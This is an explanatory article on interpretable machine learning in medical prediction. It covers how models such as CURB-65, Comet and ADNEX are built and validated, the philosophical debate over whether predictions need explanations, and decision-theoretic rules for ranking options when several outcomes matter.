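# Interpretable machine learning, predictive accuracy and what "better" means when several outcomes matter

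## Interpretable models, black boxes and the goal a model is given

Interpretable machine learning is the branch of machine learning that builds predictive models whose workings a person can read. A predictive model is a rule that turns facts about a case into an estimate of something unknown, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether a patient will survive the month. Computers derive these rules from past records. Some rules are a few points that a nurse can add up, and others are networks with a billion adjustable numbers. Many people prefer a rule they can read, even where an unreadable one might predict better. Whether that preference leads to worse predictions depends on what "predict better" means, and people decide much of that before the computer derives the rule.

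### How a predictive model comes about

Model builders start with records of past cases. They choose the inputs, which are the facts the model will use, and the target, which is the recorded quantity they train the model to predict. They also choose an objective, which is a formula that scores a model or a choice and so defines what "better" means for it. The computer searches for the rule with the best score, and the builders then test that rule on cases not used in the search.

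CURB-65, a score for adults who come to hospital with pneumonia, shows the steps on a small scale. Its developers pooled the records of 1,068 patients from Britain, New Zealand and the Netherlands. Their target was death within 30 days, and 9 per cent of the patients died in that time. They used 80 per cent of the records to find which facts were associated with death and kept the rest for testing. They used logistic regression, a standard statistical technique that gives each fact a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability.

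Logistic regression chooses the weights that minimise a sum of penalties, one for each patient. If the model put a patient's risk of death at p, the penalty is −ln p if the patient died and −ln(1 − p) if the patient lived. For a patient who died, a predicted risk of 17 per cent gives a penalty of 1.77, and a predicted risk of 41.5 per cent gives 0.88. The only outcome in the sum is whether each patient lived or died, so a long and miserable recovery counts the same as a quick one.

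The developers used this analysis to make a score that gives one point for each of five findings: confusion, blood urea above 7 mmol/l, 30 or more breaths a minute, low blood pressure, and an age of 65 or over. A 72-year-old woman who arrives confused and breathing 32 times a minute, with normal urea and blood pressure, has three points. Of the patients with three points, 17 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 0.7 per cent of those with none and 41.5 per cent of those with four. A doctor can add up the points without a computer and see at once what would change the total.

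Scores of this kind are about a century old. *FasterRisk* (2022) traces them to the sociologist Burgess, who gave prisoners between 0 and 21 points to estimate whether they would succeed on parole. Rounding a model's weights to whole numbers makes it simpler but can ruin its predictions, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), so newer methods learn the whole-number points from the data. FasterRisk produces a pool of good scores, from which users can pick the one that best fits what they know of the field.

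Comet is a far more complex medical model than CURB-65. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, trained it on 115 billion medical events from the records of 118 million patients. The largest version has a billion parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. Comet takes a patient's history as a sequence of events and generates a probable next event, then another, until it has simulated a possible future. It repeats this many times, and the share of futures that include a stroke, for example, is its estimate of the patient's stroke risk. The largest version predicted better than models built for each task alone on most of the tasks for people starting a new diabetes drug, but worse on diagnoses in patients with high cholesterol.

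### Testing a model, and what AUC measures

A model can fit its training records closely and still fail on new people, so the choice of test cases matters. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) distinguish internal validation, on people from the same population as the training records, from external validation, on people from another place, period or setting. The test of CURB-65 on the remaining 20 per cent of its records was internal. Their example of an external test uses ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers used data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and a later study tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019.

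The usual measure in such tests is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if two patients who died had 3 points and 1 point, and three who survived had 0, 1 and 2, there are six pairs of one death and one survival. The patient with 3 points ranks above all three survivors. The patient with 1 point ranks above one survivor, ties with another (which counts as half) and ranks below the third. The total is 4.5 out of 6, an AUC of 0.75.

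The AUC depends only on the order of a model's risk estimates, so it doesn't show whether the estimates themselves are accurate. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in its external test. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing all its risk estimates by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although a woman at extremely high risk would then seem to need no extensive surgery. The AUC also doesn't account for how harmful each kind of error is. Experts often recommend the more extensive operation when ADNEX estimates the risk of cancer at 10 per cent or more, which means accepting up to nine such operations on benign tumours for every one on a malignant tumour. How many are too many is a medical judgement, so Van Calster and colleagues say that no AUC is high enough to make a model "useful" by itself.

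### Reading a rule, and explaining one afterwards

A model is interpretable if a person can read and follow the rule it uses to turn inputs into a prediction. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines a black box as a model whose rule is either too complicated for a person to follow or kept secret by its owner. Comet is a black box because of its size, and COMPAS is one because its formula is proprietary. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate the chance of a new arrest.

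People often explain a black box's output post hoc, using a second method. The explanation may not match what the model computed. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the American data, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule based on race. A defendant would then read that skin colour caused the prediction, although the original model did not use race as an input. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models instead.

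Post-hoc methods can still be useful. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* describes Delphi-2M, which predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases. Post-hoc methods exposed biases that the model had learned from its training data. Waxler and colleagues claim that clinicians can study Comet's simulated futures one by one. Those futures show in detail what the model predicts, but not the rule that produced them.

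Few models are wholly interpretable or wholly black boxes. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) proposes a strict test of interpretability, which is whether a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through every step of the calculation in a reasonable time. A model's type is a poor guide to whether it passes. A linear model with thousands of weights, or a very deep decision tree, may be harder to follow than a small neural network. Even a short formula can mislead, because each weight depends on which other variables the model includes. In one of Lipton's examples, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity.

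How interpretable a model is also depends on the reader. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) judge an interpretation partly by whether it gives insight to a particular audience (*Interpretable machine learning*). A doctor diagnosing one patient needs a different interpretation from an engineer checking an image classifier for racial discrimination. A hospital doctor easily understands CURB-65, but a patient who has never heard of urea can add up the points without understanding why they are there.

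### Predicting the target, and wanting it

The HbA1c blood test shows how much a target can differ from what people want. HbA1c is haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, with glucose attached. More glucose attaches when there is more in the blood, so the test reflects average glucose over the last two to three months, as NICE's *Having your blood glucose checked* explains. Diabetes UK's *What is HbA1c?* gives 48 mmol/mol (6.5 per cent in the older units) or lower as ideal for someone with diabetes.

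One of Comet's tasks was to predict whether HbA1c would fall below 7 per cent two to four months after a change of drug. A model can predict HbA1c very well, but HbA1c is a measurable proxy for only part of what people with diabetes mostly want, which is to keep their eyesight, kidneys and hearts healthy and to feel well meanwhile. Testing a model on unseen cases can show how well it predicts its target, but no AUC can show whether that target is what people want.

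In practice, the question of how accurately a model predicts its target tends to crowd out the question of whether the target is the right one. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in health care and education about how they choose targets. One was building a model of diabetes complications and had begun with a heart condition. It proved hard to predict, so the data scientist switched to kidney function, which was closely tied to the blood markers already in the data, even though this changed the question being studied. The aim was to demonstrate a new method, and the data scientist would have worried more about the switch in a clinic. Another interviewee used an AUC of 0.7 to decide whether a project should go ahead. Standards for how well a target matched its purpose were looser, and some interviewees would accept a worse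 match for the sake of simplicity or cost. Fifteen interviews cannot show how common this habit is, but they suggest that it arises because accuracy, unlike validity, comes as a single number.

### Three things a model may leave out

A missing outcome is a result that matters to people but is not part of the objective. A route planner that minimises only travel time will rank a route over an expensive toll bridge as better if it saves two minutes. Similarly, a doctor who compares diabetes drugs on HbA1c alone leaves out weight, cost and side effects. Lipton traces the demand for interpretability to such mismatches between a formal objective and what matters in practice.

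A missing input is a fact about the case that the model is not given but an expert may know. The driver knows that a street market closes the road on Saturdays, and the planner has no data on markets. COMPAS does not use the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this. CURB-65's developers dropped albumin, a blood protein, because many hospitals could not routinely measure it, particularly out of hours. A low level was also associated with death from pneumonia, so a doctor who has the result knows something relevant that the score does not include.

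A hidden treatment effect is a pattern in past data that was caused by treatment and can be mistaken for low risk. Suppose a school crossing has had no accidents for ten years because a warden stands there every morning. A model trained on accident records will rank it among the safest in town, and a council that trusts the ranking may move the warden elsewhere. In *The risks of risk assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) say the same problem affects QRISK3, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. British doctors use it to help decide who should start on statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Its developers ignored the statins that people began during follow-up, so a person may appear to be low-risk because similar people went on to take the drug.

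A model that predicts accurately can still harm patients when it is used to decide who gets treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer of its end-stage cancer patients. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and gives the therapy only to patients with the best prospects, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would have helped. Those patients die sooner, which widens the survival gap between the two groups and raises the model's AUC.

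Someone who can read the rule may catch some of these omissions. With an open formula, a judge could see that the current crime is absent and decide how much to adjust for it. In one model that van Geloven and colleagues discuss, asthma lowers the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia. A doctor who sees this may suspect that patients with asthma did well because hospitals gave them intensive care. A missing outcome is harder to spot because it is missing from the objective, and reading the rule may not reveal that.

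Readers can also draw the wrong conclusion from a rule they can see. A model of Covid-19 deaths, fitted to records of more than 17 million adults in the United Kingdom, gave current smokers a lower risk than non-smokers, probably because it also included lung diseases that smoking causes. The researchers who fitted it warned against reading the result as causal. Policy-makers still took smoking to be protective at first, and France nearly left smokers out of its shielding policies.

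Studies therefore need to measure how much accuracy people give up when they choose a model they can read. They also need to test whether people who can see the model's rule notice what it leaves out and then make decisions that are better on all the outcomes they care about.

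## Philosophical arguments: when a prediction needs reasons

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that a prediction needs reasons whenever people cannot state their goal in full. Others think that a track record of accurate predictions is enough.

### The argument from incompleteness

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that people need interpretability when they have not fully specified the problem. Their first premise is that people want a model to be safe and fair as well as accurate, but often cannot express safety and fairness as numbers. Nobody can list every test that a partly self-driving car would have to pass, or every hidden association that might make a credit score discriminatory.

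The second premise is that a computer can optimise only what its builders put into the objective, and a test can check only what the testers measure. When an aim is missing from both, Doshi-Velez and Kim call the formalisation of the problem incomplete. Longer training and more test cases will not fix this, because both rely on the same incomplete statement of what people want.

The third premise is that a person who can see the reasoning can judge it against aims that nobody wrote down. A bank manager who cannot define fairness may still recognise an unfair reason for refusing a loan. Doshi-Velez and Kim conclude that explanations are one way to make the effects of a gap visible. They include post-hoc explanations as well as interpretable models, but the third premise holds only if the explanation matches what the model computed.

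Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's example of uncertainty, an estimate of a missile's position may be wrong, but engineers can calculate how wrong it is likely to be and plan for that. Small data sets and limited sensors cause this kind of uncertainty. Incompleteness produces a bias of unknown size. Suppose a model predicts that a drug will lower a man's HbA1c by 10 mmol/mol, give or take 6. Records of more patients could narrow that range, but if the target is HbA1c alone, the prediction would still leave out the weight he gains on the drug.

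Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five situations in which a problem is incomplete, including scientific work, safety and ethics. In scientific work, the goal is knowledge, which nobody can define completely. In safety, nobody can list all the ways a complex system might fail. In ethics, an idea such as fairness may be too abstract to encode, and some biases come to light only afterwards. For example, word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, turned out to contain unintended gender biases.

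The fourth situation is a mismatched objective, where the system optimises a proxy for the real goal. For example, a clinical system may optimise cholesterol control without accounting for whether patients will keep taking the treatment. The fifth is a trade-off between two well-defined aims, such as privacy and accuracy. People may not know how much of one they lose by gaining some of the other, and may have to decide case by case.

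Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that a system needs no explanation if its errors have no serious consequences, or if people have studied and tested it so thoroughly in real use that they trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples include ad servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Lives depend on collision avoidance, so only its record of testing and use can exempt it. A critic can therefore ask why a medical model with a long and good record should not be exempt too.

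Researchers can also reduce incompleteness by defining a goal exactly. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge that this has happened for some kinds of fairness and privacy, and that research on them has flourished without the need for interpretability.

Most standard measures score a model using only its predictions and the true answers. Lipton argues that if these measures covered everything people cared about, nobody would need an interpretation, so the demand for one suggests a mismatch between the measures and people's objectives. For example, an employer may want a hiring algorithm that finds productive staff, treats applicants ethically and obeys the law, but usually cannot optimise directly for ethics or legality.

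Lipton applies the same reasoning to trust. People may trust a crime forecast to be accurate and still doubt that it accounts for racial bias in the police records. If trusting a model only meant expecting it to perform well, a sufficiently accurate model would deserve trust and interpretability would serve no purpose. Lipton also accepts that some people may feel more at ease with a model they understand, even if understanding it has no practical use. A demand for reasons therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the model's objective leaves out something that matters.

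### The case for judging a model by its record

The philosopher Alex John London made the opposing case in 2019. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025), a review of 34 publications, describes him as a figurehead of the side that puts accuracy first. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, 2024) found 27 papers that argue against a general requirement for explanations and 17 that argue for one.

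London argues that medicine applies a double standard if it rejects a black-box model because nobody can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. Blackman and Veerapen quote a similar list that includes metformin, a common diabetes drug. Doctors use such treatments because experience and trials show that they work. Doctors are also not very good at explaining their own decisions.

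Wrong explanations can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false.

London's strongest point is that a less accurate model would fail more patients. Suppose a black-box model finds 92 per cent of cancers and an interpretable model finds 90 per cent. Among 10,000 people with cancer, the interpretable model would miss 200 more. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes London's conclusion that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits to patients will make up for the risk.

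Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory of why a good record can justify belief, which they call computational reliabilism. It holds that doctors are justified in believing a model's result if a reliable process produced it, even if no one can follow that process. Their example is dose-AI, an imaginary black-box model that calculates doses of chemotherapy. If two such models were both right in their last hundred cases, one because its method is reliable and the other by luck, the first is more likely to get the next dose right.

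To tell the two apart, Durán and Jongsma use four indicators of reliability:

- verification and validation, which compare results with known solutions and with experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result is an artefact of, for example, a poor simplification in the model;
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- the judgement of experts.

This is a stricter standard than a high test score. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) gives the example of a system that rates people's criminality from pictures of their faces. Even if it did well in a technical test, it would not count as reliable, because experts know that face shape is not a reliable sign of criminality.

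Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency does not solve the problem. A post-hoc explanation comes from a second algorithm, which may leave out variables that matter, so people need a reason to believe it too. This is a good objection, but it has little force against interpretable models, which need no second algorithm. A doctor who adds up the points in CURB-65, for example, is carrying out the rule itself. Durán and Jongsma respond to those who want interpretable models by asking whether building them would defeat the purpose of having AI. The answer depends on how much less accurate such models are, which has to be measured.

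Krishnan's *Against interpretability* (2020), which Buijsman summarises, rejects three reasons for demanding interpretable models. The first is that people need a justification for acting on a prediction. Krishnan replies, much as Durán and Jongsma do, that reliability provides one. The second is that people need to detect discrimination. Krishnan replies that they can compare a model's results across groups, and correct many biases, without interpreting the model. The third is that an expert who disagrees with a model needs some way to combine the two judgements. Krishnan thinks it is enough for the expert to know which features of the case the model considered.

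The reply about discrimination works well for groups that someone has thought to compare, but it does not help with the biases Doshi-Velez and Kim had in mind, which nobody had considered beforehand. Buijsman doubts the reply about disagreement because, in experiments, showing people which features most influenced a model's predictions has done little to improve their decisions.

### From an accurate prediction to a good result

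Drugs and models differ in ways that weaken London's comparison. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) observe that aspirin always works the same way, whereas many black-box models change as they receive new data. The world can change too. Véliz and colleagues imagine a model that correctly rates cancers as more serious in patients who live near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory has closed, but the model still raises its estimates for that postcode, and some patients have unnecessary surgery. They say that if the model is a black box, only a randomised trial would reveal the overtreatment. If it were interpretable, a local doctor who knew about the factory could question the weight on the postcode straight away.

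Blackman and Veerapen quote two more replies. The first is that the results of drug trials often carry over to ordinary practice, while a model may fail in another hospital in the same city. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease did better than experts during training, but it could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. The second reply is that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows which facts went into the decision, and can decide not to prescribe it if the patient is unlike the people in the trials.

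Blackman and Veerapen object that a doctor can also compare a patient with the people in a model's training data, and that a model can give a sensible-looking explanation for a wrong answer. Both points are right, but comparing patients reveals only the differences that the data record, and a table of ages and ethnic groups, for example, would not show that a factory had closed.

Hatherley and colleagues question London's inference that more accurate models improve patients' health. A correct diagnosis helps a patient only if the doctor interprets it properly and acts on it. Experts often reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing the algorithm perform well, and Hatherley and colleagues cite research that links this aversion to algorithms that users find opaque. Designers therefore have a reason to build interpretable models even if doctors' preference for them is only a prejudice.

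Accuracy also matters less for some tasks. In a study that Hatherley and colleagues describe, some participants thought an image-reading system only had to point out suspicious areas, since a pathologist would examine them anyway. Such users may care more about why the system chose an area than how often it is right.

Hatherley and colleagues conclude that a blanket preference for accuracy may itself be a lethal prejudice. They make a good case that higher accuracy does not guarantee better health, and note how little evidence there was in 2023 that even the most accurate medical systems had helped patients. They also claim that patients may sometimes do better with a less accurate interpretable model, but they base this on how people react to algorithms, not on a trial that compared the two kinds of system.

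The two sides are closer than they sound. Freyer and colleagues report that London also wants evidence of how a system performs in the clinic, and a trial in a clinic would include the doctors' reactions. Replying to their critics in *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) agree that medical AI is a socio-technical system, meaning that its results depend on its users as well as on the technology. They add that doctors should at least be able to judge whether its output is reasonable.

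Buijsman defends explanations by the standard their opponents use, which is whether an arrangement leads to the best decisions. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 90 per cent of cases, and a doctor makes the final decision. A doctor who always follows the model will be right in 90 per cent of cases. One who sometimes overrules it will do better only if the model was wrong in more than half of the cases overruled. Since the model is wrong in only one case in ten, the doctor needs some way to recognise its errors. In experiments Buijsman cites, people often rejected good advice and followed bad advice, so a more accurate model may not improve their decisions and can make them worse.

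Explanations may also help people to correct mistakes afterwards. Someone who has been refused a loan may accept every fact in the file and still object to the reasoning, but only if they know what the reasoning was. Developers need to know why a model went wrong to repair it. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the cause was easy to guess from the moon's shape and colour, but the causes of many errors are less obvious. Buijsman admits that hoping for precise repairs may be partly wishful thinking, since developers can often do little except retrain the model.

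Buijsman makes two larger concessions. The first is that if a black-box model still leads to better results despite all these difficulties, nobody can object to it because of its results. The second is that the explanations researchers have tested have mostly done little to improve people's decisions. Buijsman thinks those explanations did not make people understand the model, so the experiments are weak evidence about what real understanding would do. This is plausible, because the explanations did not make participants better at predicting the model's outputs, but it leaves the benefits of understanding largely unproven. Experiments with models simple enough for people to follow would be a fairer test.

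### Explaining the decision instead of the model

Buijsman proposes requiring an explanation of the decision, and giving the model a role in which people can explain the decision without referring to the model. One example is a system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The system suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would most reduce the uncertainty, rather than telling doctors whether a patient has sepsis. The doctors order the tests and can justify their diagnosis by the results, which they know how to interpret.

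In a Swedish trial of breast screening, a radiologist and an AI system examined each mammogram independently, and a woman went on to further tests if either found something suspicious. A health insurer automatically paid claims that a model scored highly and passed the rest to employees, who assessed them without the model. Anyone whose claim was rejected could therefore get reasons from the employee who rejected it.

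These arrangements also meet a demand unrelated to accuracy. Buijsman discusses philosophers who believe that people are entitled to understand and contest decisions about their lives, even if an explanation would not change the result. For example, an insurance customer can dispute a decision if an employee gives reasons for it, but not if the only justification is a score.

The model can still affect what happens before the final decision. If only the AI system picked out a woman for more tests, she will get an explanation of her eventual diagnosis, but no doctor can tell her why she had to come back. If the sepsis system fails to suggest a useful test, the doctors may explain their diagnosis from the tests they did order and never notice the omission. Buijsman's proposal protects against this only if doctors can still work out which tests a patient needs without the system.

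### Which omissions a reader can find

In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz argue that people can resolve the conflict between accuracy and interpretability without moral judgements, provided that they have specified where and for what purpose they will use the model. They define a real trade-off as a choice between two things that people cannot have at once, which is hard because each option is better in some relevant way. But the problems that concern Doshi-Velez and Kim lack a well-specified purpose. The important questions in those cases are which part of the specification is missing and whether reading the rule would reveal it.

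Doshi-Velez and Kim hypothesize that different gaps, such as those in the inputs or the costs, may call for different kinds of explanation. This hypothesis can be tried out on missing inputs, hidden treatment effects and missing outcomes.

Experts can see what an interpretable model uses, but they need their own knowledge to notice what it leaves out. Doctors who read CURB-65, for example, will notice that albumin is missing only if they already know that it matters. A list of inputs would be enough for this, and a hospital can publish one for a black-box model too, so Krishnan is right to that extent. The rule becomes useful when doctors want to adjust for the missing fact. CURB-65 gives a point for being 65 or over, so a doctor who is worried about an old patient's frailty can see that the score may already include part of that risk. The doctor still can't tell from the score how many extra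 points to add for frailty.

The incompleteness argument is strongest for hidden treatment effects, which are much harder to detect from outside the model. The published target, such as death within 30 days, and the inputs both look sensible. The model also does well in tests, because hospitals treated the test patients much as they treated the training patients. The clue may be one odd detail of the rule, such as the pneumonia model's lower risk for people with asthma, and doctors can question that detail only if they see it.

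A defender of black-box models could answer that the pneumonia model correctly predicted who dies under the usual care, and that it would be a mistake to use it to decide who needs that care. That is true, but someone has to notice the difference between these uses first, and even an interpretable model may not help them do so. If people in every group started taking statins after their risk was recorded, as may have happened in the data behind QRISK3, all the predicted risks could be somewhat too low without any single weight looking strange.

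Missing outcomes are different, because people can find them without reading the rule. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's cholesterol example, someone could study every weight in the system, learn exactly how it predicts cholesterol, and never think about whether patients take their tablets. One sentence naming the target would make the omission much easier to see. Buijsman points out that developers can publish a system's objective, along with its performance and biases, without explaining its inner workings.

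Reading the rule may even give false reassurance. If a formula for predicting HbA1c includes the patient's present weight, a doctor may assume that the model accounts for weight gain, although the drug's effect on weight was never part of the objective. When an outcome is missing from the objective, the incompleteness argument supports publishing the objective more than it supports choosing an interpretable model.

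Publishing a model's objective is not always enough to show which value judgements its recommendations depend on. Véliz and colleagues imagine a black-box model that recommends a course of chemotherapy. The patient and doctor cannot tell whether the recommendation depends on a judgement about how much pain is worth bearing for a longer life. Durán and Jongsma had considered a similar case, in which a system ranks treatments by how far they extend life, but the patient cares more about avoiding suffering. They blame the lack of choice rather than the opacity, and want such systems to offer several treatments, with information about risks and side effects. Their solution works if the developers know what the ranking is based on. But if the developers trained the model to copy cancer specialists' past choices, its published objective would be agreement with those specialists, and nobody could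 tell from that objective how the specialists weighed pain against a longer life.

People who see the same outcomes at stake may still disagree about how much each should count. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, to be safe. Others would consider it safer to wait for the first symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups believe the prediction, and explaining how the algorithm reached it would not settle which risk to take.

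## Decision theory: ranking choices when several outcomes matter

The doctors who disagree about antibiotics for a premature baby are weighing one harm against another. Decision theory, the study of how to choose well, offers several rules for turning such comparisons into a ranking. These rules can rank the same options differently, so whether one drug or model is "better" depends on the rule as well as the facts.

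An invented example shows how the rules work. Suppose a patient with diabetes wants to lower both HbA1c and weight, cares about nothing else, and knows exactly what each of four drugs would do. (With real drugs, models have to predict these changes from patient records.)

| Invented drug | Fall in HbA1c (mmol/mol) | Change in weight (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | +2 |
| B | 10 | −3 |
| C | 7 | 0 |
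| D | 10.9 | −0.5 |

### Pareto dominance

B lowers HbA1c more than C does and also takes off 3 kg, so this patient has no reason to choose C, however much each outcome matters. B Pareto-dominates C, meaning it is at least as good on every outcome and better on at least one. D also dominates C. No option dominates A, B or D, so these three make up the Pareto front.

Dominance requires no agreement about how much each outcome matters, but it often leaves many options to choose from. Each option is more likely to be best on at least one outcome when people consider more outcomes. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) mentions an analysis of military purchasing that considered seventeen objectives for a single tank.

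Dominance also holds only for the outcomes on the list. If C cost a tenth as much as B, a patient who pays for the drugs could sensibly choose C. Someone who judged that choice on HbA1c and weight alone would wrongly call it a mistake, an error that economists call omitted-payoff bias.

### Weighted sums, and the drug they never choose

To rank A against B, the patient needs an exchange rate between the two outcomes. Let w be the fall in HbA1c, in mmol/mol, that is worth as much to the patient as losing one kilogram. Each drug's score is its fall in HbA1c plus w times the kilograms lost. A scores 12 − 2w and B scores 10 + 3w, so A ranks higher only if w is below 0.4. A doctor who compares the drugs on HbA1c alone sets w to zero, perhaps without realising it.

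| Drug | Score at w = 0.2 | Score at w = 0.4 | Score at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.6 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| B | 10.6 | 11.2 | 11.8 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 11.0 | 11.1 | 11.2 |

D scores 10.9 + 0.5w. It beats A only if w is above 0.44, and B only if w is below 0.36. No value of w meets both conditions, so D never ranks first, even though no other drug dominates it.

A graph of the drugs, with the fall in HbA1c on one axis and the weight lost on the other, shows why. The midpoint of the line from A to B has a fall of 11 mmol/mol and a loss of 0.5 kg. D has the same weight loss but a fall of only 10.9, so it lies just inside the line. A weighted sum can select only options on the outer edge. Ceyhan (2026), in *ParetoChat*, calls options like D "unsupported". The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) warns that weighted sums tend to pick extreme options, which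 makes the method risky when nobody knows the shape of the Pareto front in advance.

If a clinic gave A to half its patients and B to the other half, the average result would be halfway between the two and would beat D. But Hayes and colleagues point out that patients would probably object to having their medicines picked at random, and that each patient benefits only from their own treatment. A patient who gains 2 kg on A is not helped by a stranger losing 3 kg on B. Someone who wants a moderate result on both outcomes can therefore reasonably choose D, but maximising a weighted sum will never select it.

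### Threshold rules and strict priority

A threshold rule sets a limit on every outcome but one, then picks the option within those limits that does best on the remaining outcome. If the patient refuses to gain any weight, the rule excludes A and selects D, which lowers HbA1c by more than B or C. The drawback is that how far a drug is from the limit makes no difference. A drug that lowered HbA1c by 20 mmol/mol but added 100 g would fail, even though C would pass. Among the drugs that pass, the 3 kg that B takes off doesn't improve its ranking.

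Strict priority, also called lexicographic ordering, compares options on the most important outcome first and uses the next outcome only to break ties. A ranks higher if HbA1c comes first, and B ranks higher if weight comes first. Measured outcomes rarely tie exactly, so the second outcome hardly ever affects the ranking.

Giving one outcome strict priority can make another much worse. Ceyhan used past records from the food-delivery company Just Eat Takeaway to test different ways of assigning couriers to orders. Compared with an earlier solution, giving strict priority to pickup delays reduced them from 4 minutes to none but increased delivery delays from 285 minutes to 2,034.

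Some people believe that one value outranks another in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes James Griffin's idea of "trumping", in which any amount of one value, however small, is worth more than any amount of another. A doctor who strictly applied the rule that avoiding deaths trumps comfort could never prescribe a painkiller with a one-in-a-billion risk of a fatal reaction. Griffin also describes a weaker relation, in which one value takes priority only once people have enough of the other.

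### How "more accurate" depends on a trade-off

Models that predict illness raise the same problem. A hospital might have to choose between two alarms for 1,000 patients, 100 of whom will become seriously ill. Alarm X detects 80 of them and gives 200 false alarms. Alarm Y detects 70 and gives 100 false alarms. X finds more illness but Y causes less needless treatment, so neither dominates.

Accuracy, the share of patients whom an alarm classifies correctly, is 78 per cent for X and 87 per cent for Y. An alarm that never sounded would score 90 per cent, because accuracy counts a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that in prostate cancer screening, a missed cancer can lead to a man's death, while a false alarm can lead to needless treatment that leaves him impotent.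 They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024 and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them.

Decision-curve analysis, a method for judging medical tests and models, makes the trade-off explicit by calculating net benefit:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1−p)

TP is the number of true alarms, FP the number of false alarms and n the number of patients. The threshold p is the lowest risk at which the patient or doctor would want to act. Like w in the drug example, p/(1−p) is an exchange rate, here between false and true alarms. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10 per cent, so p/(1−p) is one ninth, and nine unnecessary biopsies cancel out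 the benefit of finding one cancer.

At a threshold of 20 per cent, a false alarm counts a quarter as much as a true one. Y has a net benefit of 0.07 − 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.045, and X has 0.08 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.030. Y's result is equivalent to 45 true alarms among the 1,000 patients and no false ones. At a threshold of 5 per cent, a false alarm counts a nineteenth as much as a true one, and X has the higher net benefit, 0.069 against 0.065. The ranking switches at about 9 per cent, where X's 100 extra false alarms cancel out its ten extra true ones. Accuracy gives the same ranking as net benefit at a threshold of 50 per cent, which would suit few medical decisions.

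The AUC has the same problem. Flores and colleagues use a result by the statistician David Hand to show that, when a model's risk estimates match the observed rates, its AUC reflects an average over many exchange rates. The weight on each exchange rate depends on how the model's estimates are spread out. Two models' AUCs may therefore weight a missed cancer differently, and no doctor chose either weighting.

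Doctors may disagree widely about the threshold. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, Van Calster and colleagues report that thresholds ranged from 5 to 40 per cent in discussions with clinicians from several countries. A clinician who uses 5 per cent accepts up to 19 extensive operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour, while a clinician who uses 40 per cent accepts at most three for every two.

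The threshold also has to account for all the treatment's effects. In an example from Vickers and colleagues, a drug reduces the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1 per cent of patients a serious side effect. If the two harms are equally bad, only people with a risk of at least 10 per cent should take the drug, because a tenth of 10 per cent is 1 per cent, the same as the risk of the side effect. If whoever sets the threshold overlooks a second side effect, the threshold will be too low and the net benefit misleading.

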